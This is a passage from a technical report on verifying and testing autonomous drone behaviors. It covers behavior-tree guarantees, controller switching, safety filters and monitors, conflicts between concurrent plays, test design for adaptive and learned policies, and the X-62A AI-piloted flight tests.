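An error of one centimetre would grow to 67 metres after two turns, though a real drone's actuators would reach their limits long before that. With the opposite rule, the same two controllers reduce the error by more than 99 percent on every turn. Tests of each controller alone could not show which rule makes the error grow.

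One remedy is a minimum dwell time, which is the shortest time a controller must run before another may replace it. Each of Branicky's controllers can enlarge the state by a factor of at most √10, while its decay reduces the state by a factor of e^(−T) in T seconds. The state therefore shrinks over every stint if

```
√10 × e^(−T) < 1,   so   T > 1.15 seconds
```

A dwell time can conflict with safety when a backup controller has to brake at once. A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second covers 23 metres in 1.15 seconds, which is too far to travel before braking. Engineers can instead let the backup take over immediately and keep it in control for longer. For this pair of controllers, 2.3 seconds would be enough, however briefly the other one runs in between. The latched switches in runtime assurance have a similar effect.

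Chatter can occur even when switching doesn't make the vehicle unstable. Colledanchise and Ögren expect it wherever two plays push the state toward their common boundary from opposite sides, as when a mission play descends and an altitude play climbs. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) describes a robot that recharges when its battery is below 10 percent and otherwise works. If the level hovers around 10 percent, the robot alternates rapidly between working and recharging.

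A stored variable that keeps the robot charging until it reaches 100 percent would prevent this, but it makes the robot harder to predict. Someone who sees the robot at 60 percent battery can't tell whether it will work or keep charging without knowing what it did earlier. Biggar and colleagues prefer a small state machine above the tree, with "charging" and "working" as visible states. An operator would still need a display that shows each drone's state.

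### Multiplying success rates

If five plays each succeed 99 percent of the time, the whole sequence should succeed 0.99⁵ = 95.1 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't require the plays to be independent, but each play must succeed 99 percent of the time from every state in which the previous play may leave the vehicles, not just from convenient starting states.

Suppose that testers always start a play with fresh batteries and measure 99 percent. In a real sequence, one handoff in ten leaves the batteries low, and from there the play succeeds only half the time. Its success rate after a handoff is then

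```
0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 94.1 percent
```

If the same is true of all four handoffs, the sequence succeeds 78 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.941⁴). The failure rate is more than four times the rate predicted from the individual tests, even though every test result was accurate.

Testers can reduce this error by recording the end states of several hundred search runs and starting the escort runs from those. This gives a realistic average, but it doesn't show that escort reaches 99 percent from the worst of those states. The measurement is also no longer valid once somebody revises search, even if nobody changes escort, because the new version may end in different states.

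### Interrupted plays

*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) lists three reasons for a robot to stop an action: the action has succeeded, it has failed, or an outside event has made it inappropriate. The event can help the task, as when somebody else puts an object in its proper place, or hinder it, as when somebody moves the object farther away. It can also be unrelated to the task, like a fire alarm.

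A guarantee about how a play ends usually covers only plays that finish successfully. If an event can interrupt the play at any moment, every state along the way has to meet the entry conditions of whatever runs next. Suppose the lost-link routine flies straight home and requires the drone to start at least 60 metres up, above the trees. Escort may take a drone down to 40 metres for a closer look at the road. If the drone loses its link there, it starts the routine too low, even though escort always finishes at 80 metres. Engineers could make the routine climb first, or keep escort above 60 metres throughout.

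A play's guarantee may also not apply when the play resumes. The guarantee for escort assumes that the drone starts within 2 kilometres of the trucks, but the drone may be 3 kilometres away when the link comes back. In that case, the operator or the tree has to call search again.

The tree also has to track how much of the interrupted work is complete. Biggar and colleagues recommend conditions about the present, such as "the robot is holding the object", over conditions about the past, such as "the robot has grasped the object", which stay true even if the robot drops it. Conditions about the present work less well for searching, because a field looks the same before and after a drone has searched it. Without a record of the ground covered, a search interrupted near the end starts again from the beginning. A Sequence with memory resumes where it stopped, but it can skip a check that has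 become urgent, as with the masked battery warning found by model checking.

### Plays that repeat

Early proofs about whole behavior trees excluded loops. *Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2021) proves that a tree reaches its goal if its behaviors run in an order that never returns to an earlier one. Many useful missions don't meet this condition, including any that involve recharging.

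*An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* allows loops. For each behavior, an engineer divides the states in which it runs into three sets: states with no guarantee, states from which the behavior will reach its goal, and the goal itself. The engineer draws an arrow from one set to another wherever the vehicle could pass from the first to the second, and merges the sets in each loop into one group. If there are m groups and the vehicle leaves each one, except the final goals, within time T, it reaches a final goal within m × T.

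*An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* applies this to a robot that surveys a path too long for one battery charge. Whenever the battery falls below 20 percent, the robot goes home, recharges and sets out again. The whole cycle becomes one group. The theorem assumes that the robot eventually leaves this group, so the designer has to show that it does.

Suppose a survey drone uses 2 percent of its battery per kilometre and turns back to charge when 20 percent remains. That reserve takes it 10 kilometres, so the whole path must lie within 10 kilometres of the charger. A full battery lets it fly 40 kilometres before turning back. It uses at most 10 of those kilometres to return to where it stopped, so it surveys at least 30 new kilometres on each charge and finishes a 90-kilometre path in three flights or fewer. But if it started the path from the beginning after every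 charge, it would never get past the first 40 kilometres or finish the survey, even though flying, returning and charging each succeeded every time.

Random failures can also send a vehicle back to an earlier play. If each of N plays leads to the next with probability at least p from every state it may start in, the chance of N successes in a row is at least p^N. The vehicle therefore runs at most N / p^N plays on average before it finishes. For five plays, this bound is 5.3 plays when p is 99 percent, 8.5 at 90 percent and 160 at 50 percent. A vehicle running a long chain of unreliable plays may therefore drain its batteries before it finishes.

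The same paper covers trees that software assembles from a library, based on what must be true before each action and what the action makes true. The library is much like a playbook with written entry and end conditions. The tree reaches its goal if, among other conditions, no action undoes something that an earlier part of the tree achieved and still requires. If one branch takes a drone up to 100 metres for radio contact and the next brings it down to 60 metres to identify a truck, the drone may climb and descend indefinitely.

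### Adding a neural network

Sprague and Ögren use these results to add a neural network to a tree without losing the tree's guarantees:

```
Sequence
  Selector
    Condition: safety margin sufficient?
    Action:    emergency controller
  Selector
    Condition: time limit not yet reached?
    Action:    conventional controller
  Action:      neural network
```

The network steers as long as the vehicle is safe and the time limit has not passed. The safety result for Sequences covers the network, provided that it moves the vehicle less than d per step. After the time limit, the network never runs again, and the conventional controller, which is proven to reach the goal, finishes the task. The network can therefore delay reaching the goal by no more than the time limit. A Simplex switch that checks only safety limits has no time limit, so a network that is safe but never reaches the goal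 could stay in control indefinitely.

The emergency and conventional controllers must not work against each other. If the emergency controller brings a drone just inside the safety margin and the conventional controller immediately steers it out again, the drone stays safe but never reaches its goal. Sprague and Ögren prevent this with two boundaries. The emergency controller brings the vehicle inside an inner boundary, where the conventional controller can take over and steer it to the goal. The emergency controller intervenes again only if the vehicle crosses an outer boundary, which encloses the conventional controller's entire working region.

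The design was tested on a simulated cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The network learned from 354,918 optimal trajectories.

| Controller | Time to reach the goal | Control effort (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimum | 10.249 s | 3.696 |
| Neural network alone | 10.253 s | 3.734 |
| Conventional controller alone | 20.161 s | 8.402 |
| Behavior tree with all three controllers | 14.785 s | 4.479 |

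With the guarantee, the tree used about 20 percent more effort and took 44 percent more time than the network alone, but it still used little more than half the effort of the conventional controller. In one of the simulations the time limit was 10 seconds, slightly less than the network needed to finish. If the same limit applied to the runs in the table, a longer limit might have removed much of the delay.

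The method requires an emergency controller and a conventional controller, both with proofs, and engineers may not have such controllers for tasks like following trucks under trees. Also, if an interrupted play restarts its timer whenever it resumes, the network gets the full time limit again, so the limit no longer bounds the total delay.

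## Do guarantees survive when plays run at the same time?

Suppose an operator has six drones, three searching a valley and three escorting a convoy on the road through it. Engineers have proved that the three drones in each play stay 30 metres apart. Together, the two proofs cover only six of the 15 possible pairs of drones. The other nine pairs each consist of a search drone and an escort drone, so a search drone can collide with an escort drone while both guarantees hold.

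Plays that run at the same time can interfere with each other at any moment until one of them ends, whereas plays that run in sequence can cause problems for each other only when one takes over from another.

### What simultaneous plays share

Most plays rest on an unwritten assumption that nothing else is using what they use. The table gives examples for search and escort:

| Shared resource | What each play takes for granted | What can happen when both run |
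|---|---|---|
| Airspace | No other drone crosses its route | An escort drone climbs into the path of a search drone |
| Radio bandwidth | Three video feeds of 4 megabits a second fit on a 20-megabit link | Six feeds need 24 megabits, so pictures and commands arrive late |
| Sensors | It can point the camera | A drone serving both plays cannot watch the fields and the trucks at once |
| Battery | Nothing else drains it | A search drone that also relays radio for the escort has to land early |
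| Targets | Nobody else is dealing with them | Both plays follow one truck and leave another unwatched |
| Operator's attention | An answer comes within 15 seconds | Two questions that take 10 seconds each arrive together, and the second answer comes after 20 |

An entry condition does not solve this, because it checks the situation only when a play starts, and the other play may start later.

CCAST, a swarm of drones and ground robots under a single operator, ran into several of these problems in a field exercise for OFFSET, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency program. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, studied its "building surveillance" tactic, which sends four drones to the walls of a building and a fifth to the roof. On 16 November 2021, the mission plan started eight of these tactics within a minute, each covering several buildings.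 The drones took off from one small launch zone with position errors of up to 5 metres. A drone that could not find a clear path had to hover while it planned another, which used up a battery that lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The congestion then took up the operator's attention too, with a series of manual commands, mostly between the fifth and fifteenth minutes, to nudge drones aside, stop tactics and assign new ones.

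For the site of that exercise, Brown and Adams ran 800 simulations of different launch layouts. Placing the drones 2 metres apart produced the fewest blockages but some of the longest total delays, because drones that got stuck in a tight crowd stayed stuck. A tester who counted only blockages would have picked one of the worst layouts for delay. Launching in three waves instead of one shortened the delays, but six waves lengthened them. The best number of waves also changed with the set of buildings, so an engineer cannot store a single number in the play.

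### Two sound filters with no command in common

Plays can also conflict inside a single vehicle. Suppose a ground vehicle is driving at 20 metres a second toward an obstacle, with another vehicle close behind. One safety filter protects it from the obstacle and another protects the vehicle behind:

```
obstacle filter:   brake at 4 m/s² or more
rear filter:       brake at 2 m/s² or less
```

The vehicle can obey either filter alone, but no command satisfies both. A program that searches for the smallest acceptable correction finds no solution, and the vehicle's next action depends on how the programmer chose to handle that case.

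The trouble started earlier, when the vehicle came within 100 metres of the obstacle without braking. Braking at 4 metres a second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop, so the obstacle filter lets it drive on until it is 50 metres away. At the rear filter's limit of 2 metres a second squared, it needs 100 metres. Suppose it is 70 metres from the obstacle and has not begun to brake. Both filters classify this state as safe. But if the vehicle stays within the rear filter's limit, it hits the obstacle at 11 metres a second, and if it brakes hard enough to stop in time, it endangers the vehicle behind.

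The state therefore lies in both safe sets, yet no series of commands keeps the vehicle within both limits. In general, the overlap of two safe sets is not always a safe set, because each set may rely on a maneuver that the other forbids. In this example, an engineer who designed the filters together would make the vehicle brake at 100 metres.

Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, give an example in which neither filter limits braking. A vehicle moves straight into a right-angled corner between two walls. Suppose it moves at 20 metres a second and can brake at 4 metres a second squared while also accelerating sideways at 4. Each wall lies at 45 degrees to its path, so braking and swerving away from that wall count equally and work like 8 metres a second squared of braking:

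```
brake and swerve away from one wall:   20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m
brake straight ahead:                  20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m
```

Each filter relies on swerving, so each lets the vehicle come within 25 metres of the corner at full speed. But swerving away from one wall takes the vehicle across the other after 1.25 seconds. At 25 metres, it is also too late to brake straight ahead, because stopping takes 50 metres.

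Breeden and Panagou design each filter as if the vehicle's actuators were weaker than they are. Under certain conditions, the real actuators can then satisfy all the filters at once. Where this is not enough, an algorithm searches where the boundaries of the safe sets meet and removes the states in which no single command satisfies every filter. The vehicle loses some usable space as a result.

Engineers can also test an existing set of filters. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) describes a compatibility check that needs to run only once, before the mission, and a stricter form of compatibility that leaves room for disturbances. *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) instead builds the filters around one shared controller. If the same command always keeps the vehicle inside both filters'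 safe sets, the overlap of those sets is also safe.

Giving a vehicle another backup maneuver can only enlarge the area in which it is safe. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that the union of safe sets is itself safe, because a vehicle that can escape by braking or by turning needs only one of the two. Limits must all hold at once, so adding one may leave the vehicle with no safe command. Engineers can check the limits together once if they all belong to the vehicle, but if each play brings its own, they have to repeat the check for every combination of plays that may run.

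### Contracts between plays

A contract states what a play assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the usual notation, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, which means that any system containing M and satisfying A also satisfies G. Suppose escort drones never fly above 70 metres:

```
⟨search stays above 100 m⟩   escort            ⟨30 m between the plays⟩
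⟨true⟩                       search            ⟨search stays above 100 m⟩
─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
⟨true⟩                       escort ∥ search   ⟨30 m between the plays⟩
```

"True" means the play assumes nothing, and ∥ means the two plays run together. The engineer proves the first two lines separately, and the third follows. If somebody rewrites search, the engineer has to prove only the second line again.

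Two plays running at the same time often depend on each other. Suppose search drones stay below 10 metres a second unless an escort drone comes too close, in which case they speed up to dodge it. Suppose also that escort drones never come too close as long as the search drones have stayed below 10 metres a second. Each guarantee assumes the other, so the reasoning looks circular.

For safety properties, the argument is valid if each play's next step depends only on what the other has done so far. Both guarantees hold at the start, and if both have held up to some tick, both hold at the next, so both hold for the whole flight. A search drone would speed up only after an escort drone had come too close, and an escort drone would come too close only after a search drone had sped up, so neither violation can happen first. The argument fails if each play reacts to the other within the same tick,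 because then neither step comes before the other. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) credits this style of reasoning about safety properties to Misra and Chandy.

Circular reasoning fails for liveness guarantees, which promise that something will eventually happen. Suppose the search drones will leave the landing pad once the escort drones have cleared the approach corridor, and the escort drones will clear the corridor once the pad is empty. If both groups wait forever, neither has broken its contract, because the condition for moving never came true. The step-by-step argument doesn't work here because it needs a first tick at which something went wrong, and there isn't one. Stark proposed a rule for liveness guarantees that do not form a circle, and McMillan later found one for some that do. A simpler solution for a playbook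 is to have one play guarantee that its drones will move within a minute, whatever the other play does.

Contracts are harder to write for plays than for autopilots. In a poster cleared for release in 2014, Barron Associates, an engineering firm working for the Air Force Research Laboratory, drafted contracts for each level of control in teams of uncrewed aircraft. The inner levels had definite guarantees, such as stable attitude and accurate path tracking. For the mission level, where plays belong, the poster listed both the assumption and the guarantee as "TBD".

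### Monitors that have to switch together

Contracts also help when several monitors run on one vehicle. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives each software component its own primary controller, backup controller and monitor. The example is a small rover that visits a list of targets and must never run out of power. It has no map, so its only sure way to a charging station is to retrace its path to the last one it passed.

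When the battery is low, the mission planner switches to its backup, which orders the rover back to that station. This relies on the return trip taking no more energy than the outward trip plus an allowance. Only the backup navigation controller guarantees that, because it retraces the recorded path, while the ordinary controller may take a longer route. If each component had an independent monitor, the rover could run out of power on the way back even if the planner switched in time. Phan and colleagues therefore connect the planner's monitor to the navigation monitor, so that both components switch together.

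The planner turns back when

```
battery ≤ 2.032 + 1.524 + 2.032 + energy used since the last station
```

The three numbers cover driving on until the planner's next decision, turning around, and driving back over that last stretch. In a simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 percent of its battery left and reached the station with 0.07 percent. The researchers assumed perfect sensors and actuators and set the allowance for error to zero. If the return trip had taken 1 percent more energy than planned, the rover would have stopped short of the station.

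Ten monitored components, each running either its primary or its backup controller, have 1,024 possible combinations. With contracts, the engineer does not have to analyze each combination. But all ten components may need their backups at once, so the backups must keep the vehicle safe when they all run together.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds this kind of protection into a programming language for robots. The programmer supplies the primary controller, a proven backup and the safety limits, and the compiler generates the monitor. The monitor predicts two checking periods ahead, allowing for the worst possible commands, and returns control to the primary controller once the vehicle is well inside the safe set.

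Desai and colleagues put three such modules on a surveillance drone, for planning routes, following them and saving enough battery to land. On one test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the unproven route-following controller, 24 with the backup alone, and 14 with the two combined.

Desai and colleagues also prove that all the modules' guarantees hold at the same time if no two modules write to the same output. The proof therefore doesn't cover the braking conflict, in which both filters control the brakes. They leave coordinated switching, which kept Phan's rover from running out of power, to future work.

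In 104 hours of simulated flight over about 1,500 kilometres, the backups prevented 109 potential failures, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had ordered the switch but the computer did not run the backup in time, violating an assumption of the safety proof. The programs on board also shared processor time, and Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes. Their simulation had no wind and only fixed obstacles at known positions, so a real flight could fail in other ways too.

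A later version runs on ROS, a widely used set of robot software. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) tested it on two simulated delivery robots with three monitors each. A robot waits for the other to avoid a collision, skips a destination to stay inside the permitted area, and drives to a charger to save its battery. A robot may have reason to do all three at once, so the programmers ranked them by hand, with collisions first and the battery last. Under this ranking, a robot with a low battery may have to wait while its charge runs down. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that programmers still have to combine the monitors' decisions manually.

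### Parallel branches and exclusive teams

A behavior tree can run several plays at once with a Parallel node, which ticks all its children and succeeds when a set number of them have succeeded. Colledanchise and Natale (2021) observe in *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* that designers rarely use this node except for tasks that cannot conflict. They found a conflict in a published tree for evading missiles, where two parallel branches, "countermeasure maneuver" and "turn clockwise", could steer the same aircraft in the same tick.

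Their solution is a lock, a node above each branch that lets the branch run only when the controls are free. A waiting branch returns Running, and its priority can rise with each refusal so that it does not wait forever. *Improving the Parallel Execution of Behavior Trees* (2018) describes an earlier version that builds the lock into the Parallel node. A similar node synchronizes two actions. For example, when a robot pulls a door open, its arm pauses until its base has backed far enough away.

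The lock prevents contradictory commands, but the missile keeps approaching while the evasive maneuver waits for the lock. If the proof for that maneuver assumes that it starts when called, the wait violates that assumption. The engineer has to limit the wait and repeat the proof with the maximum delay included.

When plays share drones, an engineer has to specify which tasks need separate ones. In ordinary temporal logic, this means writing out every possible assignment. *Teaming Linear Temporal Logic* (Fawcett and Konidaris, 2026) adds operators for teams. In its language, TeamingLTL, "search ∧ escort" allows one drone to do both jobs, while "[search] ∧ [escort]" requires two groups with no drones in common. Putting a number in front of a task requires that many separate groups, and another operator applies a rule to every vehicle.

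In one example, a shop with six cashiers must keep four checkouts open. Each cashier's break time is reasonable on its own, but three of the breaks start after two hours, which would leave only three cashiers working. The checker rejects this schedule but accepts it once one of the three moves to a later break. The same problem arises when drones take turns at a charger but four must stay over a convoy.

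Software can also generate a controller from such a formula, but Fawcett and Konidaris managed this for at most eight robots before the computation took too long. Separate groups can still share airspace or radio channels, so the engineer has to write rules for those.

### Effects that appear only in a group

Two drones that meet in a gap wide enough for one will wait until their batteries run low if each has the rule "let the other go first". A random choice breaks the deadlock. Suppose that every second each drone tries to enter with probability p, and that one gets through only if nobody else tries. With n drones waiting, the chance that one gets through in a given second is

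```
n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)
```

With two drones and p = 0.5, the chance is 50 percent, so the first drone gets through after two seconds on average. With ten drones and the same p, the chance is about 1 percent and the average wait is 102 seconds. Lowering p to 0.1 cuts the wait for ten drones to under three seconds. The p = 0.5 rule would therefore pass a test with two drones even though it nearly blocks ten.

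Probabilistic model checking calculates such figures exactly. The engineer assigns a probability to each step of the model, and the checker computes the chance that a property holds. With p = 0.5, the chance that some drone gets through within ten seconds is 99.9 percent for two drones and about 9 percent for ten.

State explosion is severe in swarms. If each of 100 drones can be in five modes, such as waiting, flying and charging, the swarm has about 10^70 states. If the drones are interchangeable, the model needs to record only how many are in each mode, which cuts the number of states to about 4.6 million. That model can predict a queue at the charger, but it can't show whether two drones will collide, because it doesn't record their positions.

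One drone's avoidance maneuver can also force others to maneuver. Suppose drones fly in a row, 35 metres apart, and each keeps at least 30 metres from its neighbors. If a fault pushes the first drone 20 metres toward the others, the second has to move 15 metres, the third 10 and the fourth 5. At a spacing of 31 metres, the same fault displaces 19 other drones. If one of those drones is beside a building, it may crash even though it has no fault itself.

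In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao and Dash (2026) searched for failures of this kind, in which a false satellite position for one drone makes others veer off course and collide. Their first fuzzer found them in a popular swarm control algorithm with an average success rate of 48.8 percent, but found none in swarms with a different structure. Their second had a comparable success rate and worked on every algorithm they tested. As with adaptive stress testing, these rates measure how often the search succeeds, not how often drones crash.

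### What the remedies cost

With a fixed priority, one play or limit always wins. This is quick and easy to explain to an operator, but the losing play has no guarantee while the conflict lasts. Colledanchise and Natale add that fixed priorities create a hidden ranking among branches, which makes them harder to reuse.

*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) instead relaxes both requirements by as little as possible. In one case study, a simulated drone had to stay inside a boundary and at least 10 metres from a drone that was chasing it. If it could not do both, the software could reduce the 10 metres to as little as 2 and relax the boundary rule in a similar way. Over 25 random scenarios, this satisfied the two requirements better on average than a fixed priority did. A negative score means a violation, and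 in the worst case the drone scored −22 on the boundary rule with relaxed requirements and −46 with a fixed priority.

In that case, the drone broke even the relaxed boundary rule, because from some positions it could not avoid doing so. Chu and colleagues conclude that a fixed priority may be better when one requirement is critical. Relaxing a limit also makes sense only if the limit includes some margin. For drones like those in CCAST, with position errors of up to 5 metres, a measured gap of 2 metres does not rule out a collision.

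Reserving airspace gives each play its own area, altitude or time slot. This restores the assumption of sole use, so the proofs for single plays apply unchanged. Reservations take up space, however. The CCAST drones flew to their buildings at altitudes between 25 and 50 metres, which leaves room for only three layers 10 metres apart, and they had to descend to look at the walls. Every command also has to keep the vehicle within its reservation, but Liang and colleagues found that some autopilot commands skip the check against no-fly zones.

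A single arbiter is a program that receives every play's requests and resolves conflicts among them. It can find compromises that no play could find alone, but every vehicle then depends on the arbiter and the radio link to it, which buildings sometimes blocked in the OFFSET exercises. Chu and colleagues' program took 0.28 seconds on average to resolve a conflict between two requirements, which is short enough for their half-second control cycle but too long for a behavior tree that ticks ten times a second. An arbiter on each vehicle avoids the radio link, but it can't resolve conflicts between vehicles.

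The last option is to forbid any combination that nobody has tested. A playbook of 20 plays has 190 pairs of different plays and 1,140 groups of three. At 300 simulated runs of 20 minutes each, a thousand computers could test all the pairs in 19 hours and all the groups of three in about five days. Trying 20 different delays between the start of one play and the next would raise the time for pairs to 16 days. A ban on untested pairs is therefore practical, though an operator may need a pair that failed testing.

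Reserved airspace is the best of these remedies for collisions where there is room, because it requires no new proof about the plays and no decision in flight. A ban suits resources that are harder to divide, such as the operator's attention.

Neither remedy covers routines that start automatically. If a jammer cuts every radio link at once, all six drones leave their plays and fly home, perhaps to the same point at the same altitude. A ban on calling that combination has no effect because no operator called it. In Brown and Adams's simulations, blockages rose again after about 14 minutes, when drones with low batteries or finished tasks returned to the launch zone together. Testers have to include the automatic routines in every combination they approve, with all of those routines starting in the same second.

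## How are behaviors that adapt to the situation tested?

Testers can approve a combination of plays only if they know roughly what each play will do, but a play that adapts may do something in the field that it never did in a test. For example, the search play might space its lanes according to the haze, skip a field that another drone has covered, and plot a new route around a storm. Two flights over the same valley can then look quite different and both be correct. A passed test is less useful when more of the play can still change afterward.

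### Five degrees of adaptation

| Degree | Example in the search play | What testers still know after a passed test |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted parameters | Lanes are 80 metres apart in haze and 150 in clear air | The result holds for the values they tested, and between them if performance changes smoothly |
| Choice among branches | The drones follow roads first if someone has reported moving trucks | The result holds for the branches and switches that the test reached |
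| Replanning | Software computes a new route when a no-fly zone appears | The planner solved those problems, but the next route will be new |
| Learned policy, frozen before use | A neural network steers, and nothing in it changes after training | The same program will fly, and its success rate applies to situations like the ones they sampled |
| Learning during use | The network adjusts itself after each truck it misses | The result holds only for the version they started with |

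An adjusted parameter can cause trouble in the middle of its range even if both ends are safe. A camera mount may be steady at 10 and 18 metres a second but shake at 14, and a play that sets its own speed will eventually fly at 14. Branches are easier to test fully. If five yes-or-no conditions determine the branch, a tester can force all 32 combinations in simulation.

A planner can produce more routes than anyone could test, but a short program can check each new route before the drones follow it. For example, it can confirm that the route stays inside the permitted area and leaves enough battery to get home. As in Sha's sorting example, checking an answer is easier than finding it, so the checker deserves the most careful testing.

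Freezing a learned policy lets engineers replay a failure, unless the software adds randomness. But even a frozen policy can handle one situation well and a similar one badly. One of the networks checked with BehaVerify matched 99.95 percent of its training data and could still strand its drone.

If a play learns during use, after ten flights the crew is flying a version that no one has tested, and three drones that learn separately are running three different versions. Engineers can instead collect data in flight and retrain on the ground, which gives them a new frozen policy to test. Or they can restrict learning to one parameter with fixed limits, such as lane spacing, and test the whole range beforehand.

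Some systems combine several degrees of adaptation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes software for simulated dogfights that switched among several learned policies, each specialized for one aspect of the fight. The software chose among branches, but training shaped both the branches and how it chose between them, so a tester cannot read the switching conditions in the code as they could with a behavior tree.

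### Judging a flight that has no correct answer

In an ordinary software test, the tester compares the program's output with the right output. A drone search has no single right path, so testers check bounds and outcomes. The bounds might be that no drone leaves the search area and no two drones come within 30 metres of each other. The outcomes might be the share of the ground the cameras covered and how long the drones took to find the trucks.

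Testers can also compare two related runs, a method called metamorphic testing. If a tester mirrors the map from left to right, the drones should cover about as much ground as before. A drop from 94 to 70 percent coverage points to a fault, even though nobody knows the best route on either map.

The choice of opponent can greatly change the result. Suppose the drones sweep a valley from west to east, and the testers always use parked trucks as targets. The play may find nearly all of them, but a driver who has watched a few searches can wait in the east and cross behind the drones into ground they have already covered. If the success rate falls as the opponent gains experience, the play was relying partly on surprise. Teams in the AlphaDogfight Trials practiced against several kinds of opponent, including software that flew like a cruise missile, the other finalists' programs and expert human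 pilots. Testers should also withhold some opponents from the developers, because a policy can learn to beat only the opponents it trains against.

A play can succeed for a bad reason. If the trucks in every simulated valley stand near a road, a network may learn to look for roads, and it will then miss trucks under trees. To see why the software made each decision, testers record the sensor readings, the options it considered, the score it gave each one, and the software version. If a planner scored one route 41 and another 42, a slight change in the wind could reverse its choice. A neural network doesn't produce such a list of options, but a tester can replay the flight with the road erased from the image and see whether the network still finds the truck. An explanation the software writes afterward is weaker evidence because it may not match the calculation behind the decision.

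### A test plan for "search this area"

Suppose three drones have 20 minutes to search four square kilometres for a group of trucks. A run succeeds if they find the trucks in time. The testers choose four factors with three levels each:

- wind of 2, 6 or 10 metres a second
- open fields, woods or a village
- a radio link that is clear, patchy or jammed
- trucks that are parked, driving or hiding from the drones

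That makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Simulating each one 300 times takes 24,300 runs, or about eight hours on a thousand computers. If the true success rate in a combination is 90 percent, the rate measured over 300 runs will usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of it. If no drone breaks a bound in those runs, the 3/n rule gives a violation rate below 1 percent for that combination.

Nobody will fly 81 combinations with real drones. A designed experiment picks a few that vary all the factors together, so that each flight provides information about every factor. Nine flights are enough to pair every level of each factor with every level of the others:

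| Flight | Wind | Ground | Radio | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m/s | fields | clear | parked |
| 2 | 2 m/s | woods | patchy | driving |
| 3 | 2 m/s | village | jammed | hiding |
| 4 | 6 m/s | fields | patchy | hiding |
| 5 | 6 m/s | woods | jammed | parked |
| 6 | 6 m/s | village | clear | driving |
| 7 | 10 m/s | fields | jammed | driving |
| 8 | 10 m/s | woods | clear | hiding |
| 9 | 10 m/s | village | patchy | parked |

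Flying each row three times takes 27 flights. If the play always fails when high wind and woods coincide, it will fail on flight 8. But the plan includes only nine of the 27 combinations of levels for three factors, so it misses two-thirds of the faults that need three particular conditions. The testers therefore run all 81 combinations in simulation and add live flights wherever the simulated results look doubtful.

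The results should list every combination, because a good average can hide one that always fails, just as it can with sequences of plays.

Testers next find the conditions at which performance becomes unacceptable. Suppose the play does well over woods in winds of 6 metres a second and badly in winds of 10. The testers can add winds of 7, 8 and 9 metres a second over woods, with every radio and truck level, which makes 27 more combinations and 8,100 more runs. They might then set a rule that crews do not call this search over woods in winds above 8 metres a second. With more factors, automated failure search finds these limits in fewer runs than a full grid.

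If the play learns during use, the testers also have to restore the same starting version before every run. Otherwise, later runs would test a version changed by earlier ones.

### The X-62A flights

The best-known flight tests of learned behavior used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program let machine-learning agents fly it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*). Each team's agent had to go through simulation with the software alone, and then with the real hardware, before it could fly.

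The first campaign ran from 1 to 16 December 2022 and consisted of 12 flights for two programs. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that its agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while DARPA's fought computer-generated opponents at close range. Engineers could replace one program's agent with the other's in minutes.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes a gradual build-up from defensive maneuvers to head-on attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

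The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. Engineers retrained the agents daily, updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Each agent was therefore close to a frozen policy used for one day. The count of changed lines may understate the difference between versions, because retraining can change a network's behavior without changing any code.

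Twenty-one clean flights by one unchanged program would put its failure rate below about 13 percent. A single clean flight puts it only below 95 percent, and many of the versions may have flown only once or twice. The flights did repeatedly test the safeguards around the agents, namely the safety pilots, the build-up and the safety trip system. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the trip system let engineers revise an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Kohler's article concludes that the dogfights proved that aircraft can use such software safely. That is fair for an aircraft with pilots ready to take over, but the flights provide little evidence about an agent flying alone.

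The laboratory wanted live flights to show how the agents' behavior differed from simulation. Flying magazine reports that the agents followed all the training rules. According to Defence Connect, the Test Pilot School used simulators and planned further flights to measure how much pilots trust the agents.

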